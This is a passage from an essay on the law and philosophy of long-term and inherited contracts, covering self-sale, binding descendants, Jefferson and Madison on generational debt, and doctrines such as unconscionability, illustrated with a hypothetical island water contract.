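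An employer can still claim money, and can sometimes stop the person from working for a rival. In *Lumley v Wagner* (1852), an English court stopped a singer from performing at Covent Garden, which had made her a better offer. In *Warner Brothers Pictures v Nelson* (1936), the actress Bette Davis had nearly six years left on an exclusive contract when she agreed to work for someone else. The court barred her from other film and stage work for no more than three years.

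Such a ban can be close to an order to work. The judges in *Warren v Mendy* (1989) recognised that people who must keep using a talent to maintain it may have no real choice but to go back to the contract. In the *Wolf* case, the television company ABC wanted to keep the sportscaster Warner Wolf off a rival's programmes for two years because he had broken a promise to negotiate in good faith. His contract had already ended, and the court refused to interfere with his livelihood, though ABC could still seek damages.

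Governments can't get round these limits by making it a crime to quit. Lonzo Bailey agreed to work on an Alabama farm for a year for $144, took $15 in advance and left after a month. Under Alabama law, the state could prosecute him as if he had stolen the money. Annenberg Classroom's *Second Ala. Law Allowing Forced Labor Unconstitutional* describes how the US Supreme Court struck the law down in 1911. The Court struck down a similar Florida law in *Pollock v. Williams* (1944), after a labourer who couldn't read was sentenced to a $100 fine, or sixty days in jail if he didn't pay, over a $5 advance. A worker who leaves may owe the money, but the state can't use the threat of prison to make them work it off.

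Krawiec and Oman (2025), in *The Case for Specific Performance of Personal Service Contracts*, think courts should sometimes order executives and entertainers to work if they agreed to this remedy in writing and have roughly as much bargaining power as their employers. They point out that courts refused to give such orders even before the Thirteenth Amendment, and that having to pay huge damages may restrict someone's freedom more than finishing the job would.

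Their proposal doesn't extend to lifelong service. Before the Civil War, northern states had to decide which labour contracts were slavery under another name, and they treated the lack of a time limit as one sign. Ohio's constitution set a limit of one year. Some modern limits are longer. In a recording dispute in the New York courts, the defendants relied on a California law that makes personal service contracts unenforceable beyond seven years.

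### Selling oneself into slavery

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued against letting people sell themselves into slavery. He thought society should usually leave people to run their own lives, because their choices show what they value and because they benefit from choosing. Someone who sells themselves makes one choice and gives up all later ones. Mill concluded that the usual reason for respecting choices doesn't apply to this one, since freedom can't require that a person be "free not to be free".

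The obvious objection is that people are allowed to make many choices that can end their freedom. Mill would let an adult cross an unsafe bridge after a warning, although a fall could end all their choices. If protecting future freedom justifies banning slavery contracts, it may justify banning mountaineering too. Mill can reply that a climber asks only to be left alone, while a slave owner needs the police to bring back anyone who runs away. If the state refuses to help the owner, people can still serve voluntarily, one day at a time.

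Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), thought that a free system would let people sell themselves. He started from the idea that people have rights over themselves much like an owner's rights over property. Owners can give up their rights without wronging anyone else, so the state has no right to prevent the sale.

But a right doesn't always include the power to sell it. Only the voter may use their vote, for example, yet they can't sell it. Nozick also suggested that rights matter because people can shape their lives according to a plan of their own, which a slave can't do. He could answer that the sale may be part of the plan, as when a parent sells themselves to pay for a child's treatment. That explains why the parent signs, but if the child recovers and the parent's plans change twenty years later, the contract still prevents the parent from following the new plans.

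Feinberg argued more cautiously in *Legal Paternalism* (1971) that the state may interfere with a risky choice if it isn't voluntary enough, and that the standard of voluntariness should be stricter when the harm is greater and harder to reverse. Almost nobody of sound mind would choose slavery, so there is a strong presumption that anyone who agrees to it is confused, desperate or under pressure. Officials could test each applicant, but the tests would be expensive and sometimes wrong. Feinberg concluded that the law could reasonably treat every agreement to become a slave as involuntary.

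Yet we rely on tests for some grave and irreversible choices, such as giving a kidney to a stranger. Suppose a wealthy and contented person applies to bind themselves for ever, takes independent advice, waits two years and passes every examination. On Feinberg's argument, the only remaining problem is that the examiners might be mistaken. Most people would still object to the police dragging the person back if they changed their mind.

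David Ellerman, in *Inalienable Rights* (2010), argues that a contract to sell oneself promises something nobody can deliver. A seller can hand over a van and have no further part in how it is driven, but people can't hand themselves over this way because they still have to decide to carry out each order. Courts recognise this when an employee robs a bank on the boss's instructions and they hold both responsible. Ellerman concludes that a contract that treats a person as a tool rests on a fiction, however willingly the person signed.

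Ellerman's critics can accept that agency isn't transferable and say that the contract instead transfers a legal right to give orders and punish disobedience. A soldier, for example, takes on a duty to obey but remains responsible for what they do. Ellerman also applies his argument to ordinary employment, which he regards as renting people and would replace with firms owned by their workers. Anyone who thinks ordinary employment is acceptable therefore needs a different reason for rejecting slavery.

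Mill's argument is the most useful for ordinary long contracts because it depends on how much future choice a person gives up. He thought that perhaps only contracts about money or money's worth should allow no freedom to withdraw. Feinberg adds that the more someone stands to lose, the surer we should be that they knew what they were doing.

### A promise against one's later self

People change, so a permanent contract may bind someone who no longer shares the signer's aims. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit large estates in a few years. He is a socialist who wants to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that he will lose his ideals as he ages. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can cancel only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, whatever he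 says later, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

In middle age, he asks her to consent. The recipient of a promise can usually release the person who made it, but she may feel that the young man she made her promise to no longer exists and that nobody can release her.

It is hard to see how this can bind the older man. If he is the same person as the young man who received the promise, he can release his wife from it. If he is someone else, the young man was giving away another person's inheritance. Parfit thinks that the connections between a person's earlier and later selves come in degrees, so the young man's wishes might count for something without settling the matter. His wife could reasonably remind him of what he once believed and ask him to wait a year, which is different from treating him as dead.

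Some people with bipolar disorder make a similar arrangement with their doctors by writing a self-binding directive, which asks the doctors to treat them during a future episode of mania even if they refuse at the time. In *Reasons for Endorsing or Rejecting Self-Binding Directives in Bipolar Disorder* (2021), Gergel and colleagues analysed written answers from 565 people with the condition in the UK, and 82% supported the idea. Most of the supporters said their thinking became distorted when they were ill.

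These directives have a better claim to be followed than the Russian's document. The people who write them have often been through an episode before and know what they say and do in one. They also expect to recover, and can then change the directive if they think their doctors treated them badly. The Russian was trying to overrule a healthy adult who had changed his mind.

Dementia is harder because the person won't recover. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seems very happy. He imagines that she had signed a document, while she was well, refusing life-saving treatment if she developed the disease. Dworkin would follow it, since people care about the shape of their whole lives and Margo can no longer form a view about hers. Rebecca Dresser objects in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that the healthy Margo may not have known what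 her later life would be like. Dresser's objection is stronger if Margo now shows that she wants the treatment. Sun's argument that nobody can give up in advance the power to protect their own body would also count against forcing the earlier choice on Margo.

### Leaving instead of understanding

Mill also argued in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) that we have reason to trust people's judgement of their own interests when it comes from experience, but much less reason when they decide beforehand and can't reverse the decision after experience has proved it wrong. This suggests that the less a party understands when signing, the stronger its case for a right to leave.

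Suppose a household can't tell whether a new water system will suit it. There is an even chance that the system will leave it 100 a year better off or 150 a year worse off, and it will know which after one year. Over ten years, its average result depends on whether it can leave:

| Terms | Average result over ten years |
|---|---|
| No right to leave | Loses 25 a year, or 250 in total |
| Can leave after a year for nothing | Gains 425 |
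| Can leave after a year by paying 1,200 | Loses 175 |

If the household can leave for free, it has an even chance of gaining 1,000 or losing only the first year's 150. The right to leave would be worth nothing to a household that already knew the system was good. An exit fee of 1,200 removes most of the right's value, so people who have a contractual right to leave can still be almost as badly off as if they had none. The same is true if the household has no other source of water, even when leaving is free.

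A right to leave also can't help people who don't find out that something is wrong. A household will notice brown water within a day, but its children might drink water containing a little lead for years before anyone notices. The right can make up for some of the understanding people lack at the start, provided they can judge the results.

Letting customers leave need not reward them for failing to read the contract, because they would still have to pay for what they had already used. The company need not lose what it spent on them either. If it builds a plant for 2 million that will last twenty years, and the customers leave after five, they could owe it the remaining 1.5 million, less whatever it can get by selling or reusing the plant. They would know the cost of leaving from the beginning, and it would fall every year.

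Some commitments are valuable because people can't easily leave them. Krawiec and Oman give the example of Jennifer Lawrence, a rising actress but not yet a major star when Lionsgate cast her in *The Hunger Games*. Once the first film came out, the studio couldn't replace her in the sequels without ruining the series. Employers who fear losing such a person may invest less in them, or may use terms such as repayment clauses and bans on working for competitors, which can be more intrusive than a fixed term of employment.

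This is a good argument for letting people commit themselves for the length of a project, but a weaker one for permanent contracts. Many lasting commitments don't need a permanent duty to serve. Someone who gives a meadow to a nature trust can't take it back, but owes the trust no further work. A monk may vow to stay in a monastery for life, and the vow may mean a great deal to him, even though no court would send him back if he left. Some people would trust a partner more if the law barred the partner from leaving, but for personal service, the risk of trapping someone seems worse than the loss of that assurance.

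### The island's third clause

The islanders' third clause gives the contract no end date but doesn't expressly make it permanent, so an English court might well read it as letting either side leave on reasonable notice. The fourth clause makes this less certain, because a contract that binds descendants looks like one meant to be permanent. A French court would give the islanders a right to leave in either case.

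The islanders only have to buy water and power, so the contract isn't a form of slavery. But they can't do without water, and the contract has no clause letting someone who moves to the mainland stop paying. They also understand very little about what they are buying, so they have a strong claim to be allowed to leave after trying it.

An equal right to leave could hurt the islanders. The company could give notice too, as the waterworks did to the hospital, and they would have to find another supply. That might be manageable in the first year, while the old wells still work and people remember how to run the pumps. After thirty years, the wells may have silted up and the people who ran them may be dead. The Court of Appeal expected the firm in Zaha Hadid's case to need less notice as the years passed, but the island company should have to give more notice the longer the contract runs.

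A fairer clause would give the two sides different rights:

> This contract lasts five years and continues after that only if the islanders vote to renew it. After the first year, the islanders may vote to end it on six months' notice. They will then pay the part of the plant's cost that the company has not yet recovered, as shown in Schedule C. The company may leave only on three years' notice. Until the contract ends, the company will keep the old wells and pumps working and pay for a yearly test in which the islanders run them without its help. Anyone who moves away may stop paying after one month.

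The yearly test matters as much as the right to leave, because if the islanders can't get through a weekend on the old pumps, they will find out while the company is still there to repair them.

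## Can an agreement bind people who are not yet born?

A contract normally puts duties only on the people who made it, a rule lawyers call privity of contract. Courts apply the rule less strictly to benefits, so a father can buy life insurance that pays his daughter, and she can often claim the money although she signed nothing. But his contract with the insurer can't require her to pay the premiums.

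People who are not yet born are not parties to any contract that exists today. They can't agree to one, object to it or appoint anyone to speak for them. Yet they will probably pay interest on old public debts, live under old treaties (including those with indigenous peoples) and buy land that earlier owners promised not to build on. The law has several ways around privity, the rule that only the parties to a contract have rights or duties under it, and some reach further into the future than others.

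### Signing for someone else

An agent can sign a contract for another person only with that person's authority. In February 2019, Jennifer Santiago took her two children to a Sky Zone trampoline park in Philadelphia. To get in, she had to sign a form on behalf of herself, her husband, her children and a long list of relatives and heirs. An adult jumped onto three-year-old Isabella's trampoline, and Isabella fractured her knee. Her parents sued, and Sky Zone asked the court to send the case to arbitration.

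In *Santiago v. Philly Trampoline Park, LLC*, Donohue (2025) explained for Pennsylvania's highest court why Isabella's father wasn't bound by a form his wife had signed. An agent's authority has to come from the person they represent, so she couldn't create it by signing a statement that she had it. The park, Sky Zone, objected that he had never told it she lacked authority, but he hadn't known she was going there. People who don't exist yet can't give anyone authority to act for them either.

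Parents can make most decisions without a child's permission, but they may lack the power to sign away the child's rights. Donohue reasoned that Pennsylvania parents have custody of their children but no control over their property, and that a right to sue is property. In court, a guardian represents the child and a judge must approve any settlement. The arbitration rules in Sky Zone's form provided for neither. Two of the seven justices partly disagreed. In an opinion issued with the ruling (Supreme Court of Pennsylvania, 2025), they argued that arbitration changes only how a child's rights are processed, and that the majority had no support for treating it as always worse for children.

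The court didn't decide whether the form's waiver of liability bound Isabella, and American courts disagree about such waivers. The best-known decision upholding one is Battaglia (2013), in *BJ's Wholesale Club, Inc. v. Rosen*. Russell Rosen had signed a waiver so that his children could use a shop's free play area. Fifteen months later, his five-year-old son fell off a plastic hippopotamus onto thinly carpeted concrete and needed emergency surgery on his skull. A lower appeal court had let the family sue, partly because a business can insure itself and spread the cost among its customers. Maryland's highest court reversed, with two judges dissenting, because it didn't think a play area affected the public interest enough to override the waiver.

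Hansen (2024) notes in *Sign Here* that Minnesota's highest court avoided deciding in 2022 whether a parent's waiver can bind a child. A mother had signed a waiver for her seven-year-old son's visit to an inflatable play area, where he suffered a brain injury. He sued when he turned eighteen, and the court rejected the waiver because of its wording. Hansen thinks judges should ask whether a particular waiver supports the child's well-being, instead of treating parental authority as decisive.

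Parents usually know their children and want the best for them. That is a good reason to let them decide whether a child goes trampolining, but a weaker reason to let them give up the child's compensation, since doing so mainly helps the business. In any case, a parent's authority covers a particular child and ends when the child grows up, so even a court that agreed with Maryland's would have no reason to let a parent bind great-grandchildren.

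### Companies, land and the dead hand

A company can owe money long after everyone who ran it has died, because the law treats it as a single continuing person. Someone who buys a share in a company with a forty-year-old loan doesn't personally owe the lender anything and can normally lose only what they paid for the share. States carry debts and treaties from one generation to the next in a similar way. But unlike shareholders, citizens are born into the state, pay its debts through their taxes and can't sell their membership.

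Burdens can also pass with land. In 1808, the owner of the garden in London's Leicester Square sold it to a buyer who promised to keep it open. A later owner, who had known about the promise when he bought the garden, wanted to build there. The court stopped him in *Tulk v Moxhay* (1848). English courts are less willing to make later owners carry out a promise to do or pay for something. In *Rhone v Stephens* (1994), the House of Lords held that the new owner of a house didn't have to repair a neighbour's roof, although a previous owner had promised to. American courts enforce more of these promises, which is how homeowners' associations can charge fees to each new owner.

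The English philosopher John Locke argues in *Second Treatise of Government* that a father can't bind his children by any agreement, because a grown son is as free as his father. But the father can attach conditions to his own land, and the son must accept them if he wants it. Locke thought such conditions were compatible with freedom, since the son can turn the land down, although refusing is hard if he has no other way to make a living.

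English judges developed the rule against perpetuities to stop owners from attaching conditions to their property that could control it for centuries. Under the traditional rule, a gift of a future interest in property is void unless it must take effect, if at all, no later than 21 years after the death of someone who was alive when the gift was made.

Suppose Ann dies in 2026 and leaves her cottage to the first of her grandchildren to reach 25. Her only child, Tom, has no children yet. A lawyer would look for any possible sequence of events in which the gift takes effect too late:

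- In 2027, Tom has a daughter.
- In 2028, Tom dies, as might everyone else who was alive in 2026.
- In 2049, the 21 years run out.
- In 2052, Tom's daughter turns 25.

The gift is void from the start, even if Tom actually lives to be ninety. If Ann had chosen 21 instead of 25, it would have been valid, because every child of Tom's will reach 21 within 21 years of his death. (The law allows extra time for a pregnancy.)

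South Dakota abolished the rule against perpetuities in 1983, and Ireland did so in 2009. Several other American states have abolished it or let trusts last for centuries, partly to attract business from wealthy families. England still limits most new trusts to a fixed period of 125 years. The rule concerns interests in property, so it wouldn't cancel an ordinary duty to pay for water. But the concern behind it is still relevant, because people can't adapt to new circumstances if their ancestors have already decided how everything must be used.

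### Agreeing by staying

Governments claim authority over everyone born in their territory, and philosophers have long wondered how this could rest on consent. Locke answered that people consent tacitly when they own land in a country, lodge there for a week or even travel on its roads. They must obey its laws while they do so, but they can give up any land they own there and leave. But someone who expressly joins a country is a subject for life. If an island followed these rules, the original signers' children could leave even though the signers themselves never could.

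The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought very few people had consented even tacitly. In *Of the Original Contract*, he asks whether a poor peasant is free to leave his country if he speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. He compares the peasant to a man who was carried onto a ship while asleep. The man can leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning, so staying aboard doesn't show that he accepts the captain's authority.

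Hume adds that people can't consent to something unless they believe they have a choice, and most people think they owe allegiance simply because of where they were born. He says the best example of tacit consent is a foreigner who learns about a country's government and laws before moving there.

Hume's objection is convincing, and it applies even more strongly to a waterworks that supplies an entire island. The objection doesn't show that people owe their government nothing. Hume called consent the best foundation of government, but concluded that there must be another because real consent is so rare.

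### Jefferson's nineteen years

In September 1789, Thomas Jefferson was the American minister in Paris, where revolutionaries were drafting a new constitution. He wrote to James Madison to ask whether one generation could bind another. *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* starts from the principle that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that the living have a right to use it and keep what it produces. Jefferson argues that if the dead could pass on their debts with the land, they could spend its produce for generations to come, and the land would really belong to the dead.

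Jefferson first imagines a generation whose members are all born on the same day, come of age together at 21 and die together 34 years later. At 21 they can take on debts lasting 34 years, at 22 debts lasting 33 years, and at 54 debts lasting only one. The next generation then starts with no debts.

Real generations overlap, so Jefferson turns to mortality tables by the French naturalist Buffon, which give the ages at which 23,994 people died. He supposes that the same number are born every year and die at those ages. The society would then always have 617,703 members, 348,417 of them over 21. Half of those adults would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounds up to 19 years.

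The halfway point matters because people who had no say in the debt are then about to become the majority. The number of adults stays the same, so by the time half the original adults have died, an equal number of younger people have replaced them. Jefferson concluded that no debt, law or constitution could be valid for more than 19 years. Longer lives would lengthen the term. It would be 30 years on an island whose adults were evenly spread between the ages of 21 and 81 and all died at 81.

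He also imagines a loan to show how unfair long debts can be. Louis XV's generation borrows money from Genoa to "eat, drink, and be merry", pays no interest for 19 years, and promises that France will then pay 12⅝% a year for ever. This is equivalent to an ordinary 5% loan, because a debt of 100 that grows at 5% a year reaches about 253 after 19 years, and 5% of 253 is about 12.6. The lenders therefore lose nothing by waiting, and the borrowers' children pay for everything their parents spent.

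Jefferson argued that a new generation's power to repeal old laws is not enough, because repeal is difficult. The people can't all assemble, representation is unequal, and factions and bribery get in the way. A law that expires avoids these obstacles, because its supporters have to win a new vote to keep it. This is a good argument for contracts that end unless the customers renew them, even if nobody accepts his figure of 19 years.

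### Madison's reply

Madison admired Jefferson's idea but doubted that it would work. In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, he replied in February 1790 that nature gives the living only the earth in its natural state. The dead drained fields and built roads, and people who benefit from those improvements owe something in return. He added that a country may borrow to repel an invader whose conquest would have harmed many later generations. Madison thought America's debt from its war of independence might be an example, and that 19 years might be too short to pay it off.

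Madison proposed a different test, that the debts the dead leave to the living shouldn't exceed the benefits they pass on. He also had practical objections to laws that expire. If property rights depended on a law with an expiry date, land would lose value as that date approached, and people would fight over what should replace the law.

Madison thought only tacit assent could resolve these difficulties, and he was willing to infer it whenever people didn't object. He pointed out that Jefferson needed it too, since a majority can bind a minority only because everyone has accepted majority rule, and young people who come of age have never expressly accepted it. This answers Jefferson's claim that the living generation can act as one body, but it doesn't answer Hume, because silence is weak evidence of consent when people can't leave and don't know that they may object.

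### A sea wall and a festival

The two letters give different answers about public debt. Suppose a town borrows 60 million for a sea wall that will last 60 years and prevent 3 million of flood damage a year. Ignoring interest, it could repay the loan over the life of the wall or within Jefferson's 19 years:

| | First 19 years | Next 41 years |
|---|---|---|
| Damage prevented | 57 million | 123 million |
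| Payments if the town repays over 60 years | 19 million | 41 million |
| Payments if the town repays over 19 years | 60 million | Nothing |

With a 60-year loan, everyone gains. With a 19-year limit, which is meant to protect later residents, the first group pays 3 million more than it gets back and may decide not to build. Later residents would then owe nothing but have no wall, and would lose 123 million.

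If the town spends the 60 million on a festival instead, its grandchildren inherit the debt but no benefit. Under Madison's test, they should pay for the wall but not the festival, which seems right. But the people who borrow also decide what counts as a benefit to their grandchildren, and they have strong reason to exaggerate it. Despite his doubts, Madison said he would welcome Jefferson's principle as a check on a generation tempted to burden its successors unfairly.

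Refusing to pay an unfair debt may also hurt living people. If the town borrowed from its own residents, their children inherit the bonds as well as the debt, and cancelling the debt would take money from some of them to help the others. Jefferson suggested announcing the limit in advance so that lenders would know about it before they lent. He didn't urge France to stop paying its existing debt, which he thought small enough that paying it was a matter of honour or expediency.

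### Three reasons to bind descendants

The sea wall supports the argument that people who never agreed can be bound because they should contribute in return for what they receive. But people can't always refuse a benefit. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick imagines neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns spending a day entertaining everyone. You have enjoyed listening from your window, but he doesn't think this obliges you to give up a day when your turn comes.

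The neighbours' case is weaker than the town's, because people need protection from floods and can do without a loudspeaker. Even so, a benefit can justify charging at most a fair price for it. Someone who drinks the company's water should pay for it, but that is no reason to make them buy it for life or give up the right to sue if it makes them ill.

Another argument is that descendants belong to a body that outlives its members. The politician and writer Edmund Burke gave the most famous version in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), an attack on the Revolution. He described the state as a partnership in science, art and virtue that must include the living, the dead and those yet to be born, because no single generation can achieve the partnership's aims. He concluded that the living had no right to break it up whenever they thought they could improve on it.

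Burke's idea of a partnership between generations describes a legal system or a university well, since either would be worth little if each generation started again. But partners in an ordinary business have a say, and the living can't raise their objections with the dead. Burke contrasted the state with partnerships in pepper, coffee and tobacco, which the partners may dissolve as they please. A contract to supply water seems closer to those trading partnerships than to the state.

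Membership explains why a state can't escape its debts by electing a new government, but that explanation is much less convincing when the members had no say. Some lawyers hold that a nation needn't repay "odious" debts, which a despot took on against the nation's interests from lenders who knew what was happening. International courts haven't established this as a rule, and South Africa's first democratic government chose to honour the debts of the apartheid state. It wanted to borrow again, which was a practical reason to repay but doesn't show that the earlier rulers' promises bound it.

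The last argument is that descendants would have agreed if anyone could have asked them. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that hypothetical consent is not consent, even of a weaker sort. In his example, you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, when you didn't know its value. On Tuesday you learn that it is a masterpiece. Nobody can make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday by pointing out that you would have agreed on Monday.

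People who have to act before they can ask for consent, like the medic with the trapped refugee, can still go by what the other person would have agreed to. Parents can do the same when they connect a baby's home to the water supply. But children can be asked once they grow up, so hypothetical consent supports at most a temporary arrangement, which lapses unless the children accept it as adults.

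### People who owe their lives to the deal

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit raised what is now known as the non-identity problem. He imagines a community that chooses a cheap energy policy and buries its nuclear waste. Centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands of people, whose lives were nonetheless worth living. The policy had changed how people lived, and therefore who met whom and when they had children. With a safer policy, different people would have been born. None of the victims is worse off than they would otherwise have been, because otherwise they wouldn't have existed. Parfit still thought the choice was wrong, but he couldn't explain why in the usual way, by saying that it made its victims worse off.

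The island company could try the same argument. Suppose Clara's grandparents met while laying its pipes. When she grows up and objects to the contract, the company tells her that she would never have been born without the contract.

The best reply is that Clara objects to what the company is demanding from her now, not to the signing. If the company stopped today, she would still exist and be better off. A person born into slavery can likewise object to the owner who keeps him enslaved, even if his parents met only because that owner had bought them both.

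This reply works against people who enforce an old agreement, because they can stop. It doesn't help if the harm happened before Clara was born and nobody can undo it. If the company ruined the spring sixty years earlier, nothing it could do today would give her the spring back. The problem doesn't arise for children who were already alive when the islanders signed.

### The island's fourth clause

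The islanders' fourth clause is meant to bind their descendants. A court would almost certainly refuse to enforce it against those descendants personally, since they never agreed and nobody had authority to sign for them. The children already living on the island would probably keep their right to sue as well. Even Battaglia counts public utilities among the services for which Maryland courts won't enforce waivers.

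The company could get closer to what it wants by signing with the island's council, which would remain bound as its members changed. It could also ask landowners to promise not to drill new wells, and an English court might enforce that promise against later owners, though not a promise to keep buying water. But neither approach would make the descendants parties to the contract.

A fair replacement might read:

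> This contract is between the company and the island council. People who have not signed it owe the company nothing except a fair price for the water and power they use. Every islander who is of age may vote at each renewal. The company will do nothing to the spring or the wells that it could not reverse within five years.

Renewing the contract every five years would be much better for young people than Jefferson's limit. On the imaginary island where the 400 adults are evenly spread in age, about 33 people come of age every five years, and they would wait at most five years for a vote. By the end of a 30-year contract, 200 of the adults would never have had one.

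The last sentence of the new clause matters most, because the company can keep people as customers without binding them legally. Once the old wells and pumps are beyond use, the islanders' grandchildren will have to accept whatever terms it offers. They would be legally free to refuse, but only in the way that Hume's passenger, carried aboard a ship asleep, is free to leave by jumping into the sea. A judge could quickly cancel clause 4, but that would not restore the islanders' own water supply.

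The people who sign therefore have a duty to their descendants, whether or not the contract binds those descendants. They may use the island's water and even change how the supply works, as long as they leave the next generation one that is at least as good and a practical way to run it without the company. They should want much better evidence of safety for a permanent change than for a reversible one, because the people who will live with it longest can't vote against it.

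## What protects a party that cannot judge the deal?

The islanders' descendants can't speak up when their parents sign. Adults who sign for themselves may be little better placed if they can't judge what they are signing. Courts don't cancel a contract merely because one side was richer, cleverer or better informed, since few contracts would survive. They look for something more, and common-law countries have five main tools:

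| Tool | What sets it off | Who has to prove what | What the court does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incapacity | The signer was too ill, confused or drunk to understand the deal | The signer proves it | Lets the signer cancel |
| Undue influence | The signer relied on the other party's guidance, and the deal needs explaining | The signer proves both; the other party must then show that the signer chose freely | Lets the signer cancel |
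| Unconscionability | One side couldn't protect its interests, and the deal is unfair | The weaker party proves both; in Australia, the stronger party may then have to show that the deal was fair | Cancels the deal or removes the unfair term |
| Reading against the author | A term has two reasonable meanings | The other party shows that the term is unclear | Keeps the contract but picks the meaning that hurts its author |
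| Fiduciary duty | One party has undertaken to serve the other's interests | The weaker party proves the relationship and the conflict of interest; the stronger must then prove informed consent | Cancels the deal, takes away profits or awards compensation |

### Illness, trust and unclear words

Incapacity protects the fewest people. In England and New Zealand, a person who lacked capacity can escape a contract on this ground only if the other side knew of the incapacity or had reason to. In *Hart v O'Connor* (1985), an 83-year-old New Zealander of unsound mind sold his family's farmland to a buyer who didn't realise anything was wrong. The Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court of appeal, let the sale stand. The islanders are all of sound mind, and being unable to follow an engineer's calculations isn't incapacity in this sense.

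Undue influence concerns misplaced trust. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman joined a religious sisterhood and gave it about £7,000. Its rules forbade members to consult outsiders without the superior's permission. The judges found no sign that the superior had bullied her or wanted the money for herself. They still thought the woman could have recovered what was left if she hadn't waited about six years after leaving.

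The stronger party usually answers such a claim by showing that the signer had independent advice. *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001) concerned wives who had mortgaged their homes to secure their husbands' business debts. The House of Lords told banks to make sure that a solicitor explained the risks to the wife without her husband present. If she then chooses to sign a bad deal, it will normally bind her.

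The mildest protection is the rule that courts read unclear terms against the party that wrote them. In an English case from 1954, a car insurer refused to pay because six people were riding in a five-seat car and the policy excluded any "load" greater than the car was built for. The court decided that "load" meant weight, such as a van's cargo, and made the insurer pay. The rule gives companies a reason to write clearly, but it doesn't protect customers from a harsh term that is clear.

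### The Amadios' guarantee

Giovanni and Cesira Amadio were Italian migrants to Australia, in their seventies, with limited English. Their son Vincenzo ran a company that owed money to its bank, and he asked them to mortgage a property to support the company's overdraft. According to the law firm Johnston Withers, he told them the mortgage was for $50,000 and would last six months. The document secured everything the company owed or might later owe.

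Australian Contract Law's *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio* records that the branch manager brought the guarantee to the parents' home but didn't explain it. The bank knew that their son's company was in trouble, but the parents didn't, and nobody had suggested that they see a lawyer. The company then collapsed, and the bank demanded $239,000 from the parents.

In 1983 the High Court of Australia cancelled the guarantee, with one judge dissenting. Justice Deane's reasoning, now the standard account, was that the Amadios had a "special disability", meaning a serious weakness in dealing with the bank, and that this weakness was obvious enough to the bank to make accepting their signatures look unfair. The bank then had to show that the deal was fair, and it couldn't. The court didn't hold the Amadios to the $50,000 they had expected to risk, because they wouldn't have signed at all if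 they had known the company's true state.

The bank hadn't told the lie, but it took advantage of two people it had good reason to think didn't understand. Australian judges have since stressed this part of the case. In *Kakavas v Crown Melbourne* (2013), a compulsive gambler failed to recover about $20 million he had lost at a casino, because he couldn't show that the casino knew, or deliberately ignored, that he was unable to protect himself. Bigwood, Ridge and Paterson, looking back at *Amadio* after four decades, question whether the doctrine has fixed elements.

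### A delivery driver in Toronto

Canadian law can protect a weaker party even if the stronger party didn't know about the weakness. David Heller delivered food for UberEats and earned C$400 to C$600 a week before tax and expenses, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's plain-language summary of his case. To get the work, he had to click to accept a standard contract that sent every dispute to mediation and then arbitration in the Netherlands. In 2017 he sued in Ontario, arguing that he and other drivers were employees. Starting the arbitration would have cost him US$14,500, most of his annual income.

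In *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2020), the Supreme Court of Canada asked whether one side had been unable to protect its own interests when it made the contract, and whether the resulting deal was unduly bad for that side or unduly good for the other. Justices Abella and Rowe, writing for the majority, described two common ways this inability can arise. In the first, a party needs the deal so badly that it would accept almost any terms, like the captain of a sinking ship. In the second, which they called "cognitive asymmetry", only the other party can fully understand the terms.

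How a judge tests the fairness of the deal depends on why the weaker party was vulnerable. Almost any offer would leave the captain of a sinking ship better off, so the judge asks whether the rescuer charged far more than the usual price. If the weaker party did not understand the deal, the judge asks whether the terms defeat what that party could reasonably have expected.

Reading the contract wouldn't have helped Heller, because it didn't mention fees and made only a routine reference to the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, which Uber hadn't attached. The court struck down the arbitration clause and let his lawsuit continue.

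Uber had argued for a stricter test, under which the weaker party would have to prove that the deal was grossly unfair, that they had no suitable advice, that the imbalance was overwhelming, and that the other side had knowingly exploited them. The majority refused because people lose as much from accidental exploitation as from deliberate exploitation. A company that never speaks to the people who click on its contract could also defeat the requirement of knowing exploitation every time.

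Justice Brown agreed that the clause was invalid, but his reason was that it denied Heller access to justice. He warned that the majority had greatly widened unconscionability without telling judges how to apply it. Justice Côté dissented and would have sent Heller to arbitration if Uber paid the starting fees in advance. That would have solved Heller's immediate problem, but other drivers would still have seen a clause that seemed to require a trip to Amsterdam, and most would probably have given up their claims.

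### When inequality is enough

Inequality alone wasn't enough in either case. If Uber's contract had offered a free arbitrator in Toronto, Heller would probably have lost, even though he would have had just as little power to negotiate. The majority said a standard contract doesn't prove inequality by itself, and that a good explanation can make up for difficult terms.

English law is more cautious. In *Lloyds Bank v Bundy* (1975), Lord Denning proposed a general principle that courts should relieve people of unfair deals caused by unequal bargaining power. *Unconscionability, Undue Influence and the Limits of Intervention in Contractual Dealings*, a note on *Amadio*, describes his judgment as one of the fullest statements of judges' growing willingness to intervene. But in 1985 the House of Lords doubted that English law needed such a principle, because Parliament had already passed laws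 to protect consumers and borrowers.

In the United States, Bar-Gill and colleagues would look at the market before deciding that a gap in ability matters. A gym member may know much less than the gym about contracts, but many people compare exit fees when they join, so a gym with a terrible fee will lose business. Hardly anyone chooses a gym by its arbitration clause, so competition doesn't improve that clause, and courts should examine it more closely. Their test works well for gyms but does little to help the islanders, who will have no competing waterworks to turn to once the company is running theirs.

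### When the stronger party has to serve the weaker

A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, has undertaken to look after someone else's interests. Ordinary parties to a contract may each try to get the best deal for themselves, but a fiduciary can't do this at the other person's expense unless that person agrees after learning all the relevant facts.

In 1957 the Musqueam, a First Nation in Vancouver, surrendered 162 acres to the Canadian government, which was to lease the land to a golf club. Officials then agreed to a lease on much worse terms than the Musqueam had approved, without asking them again. In *Guerin v. The Queen* (1984), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the government had broken a fiduciary duty and restored an award of $10 million.

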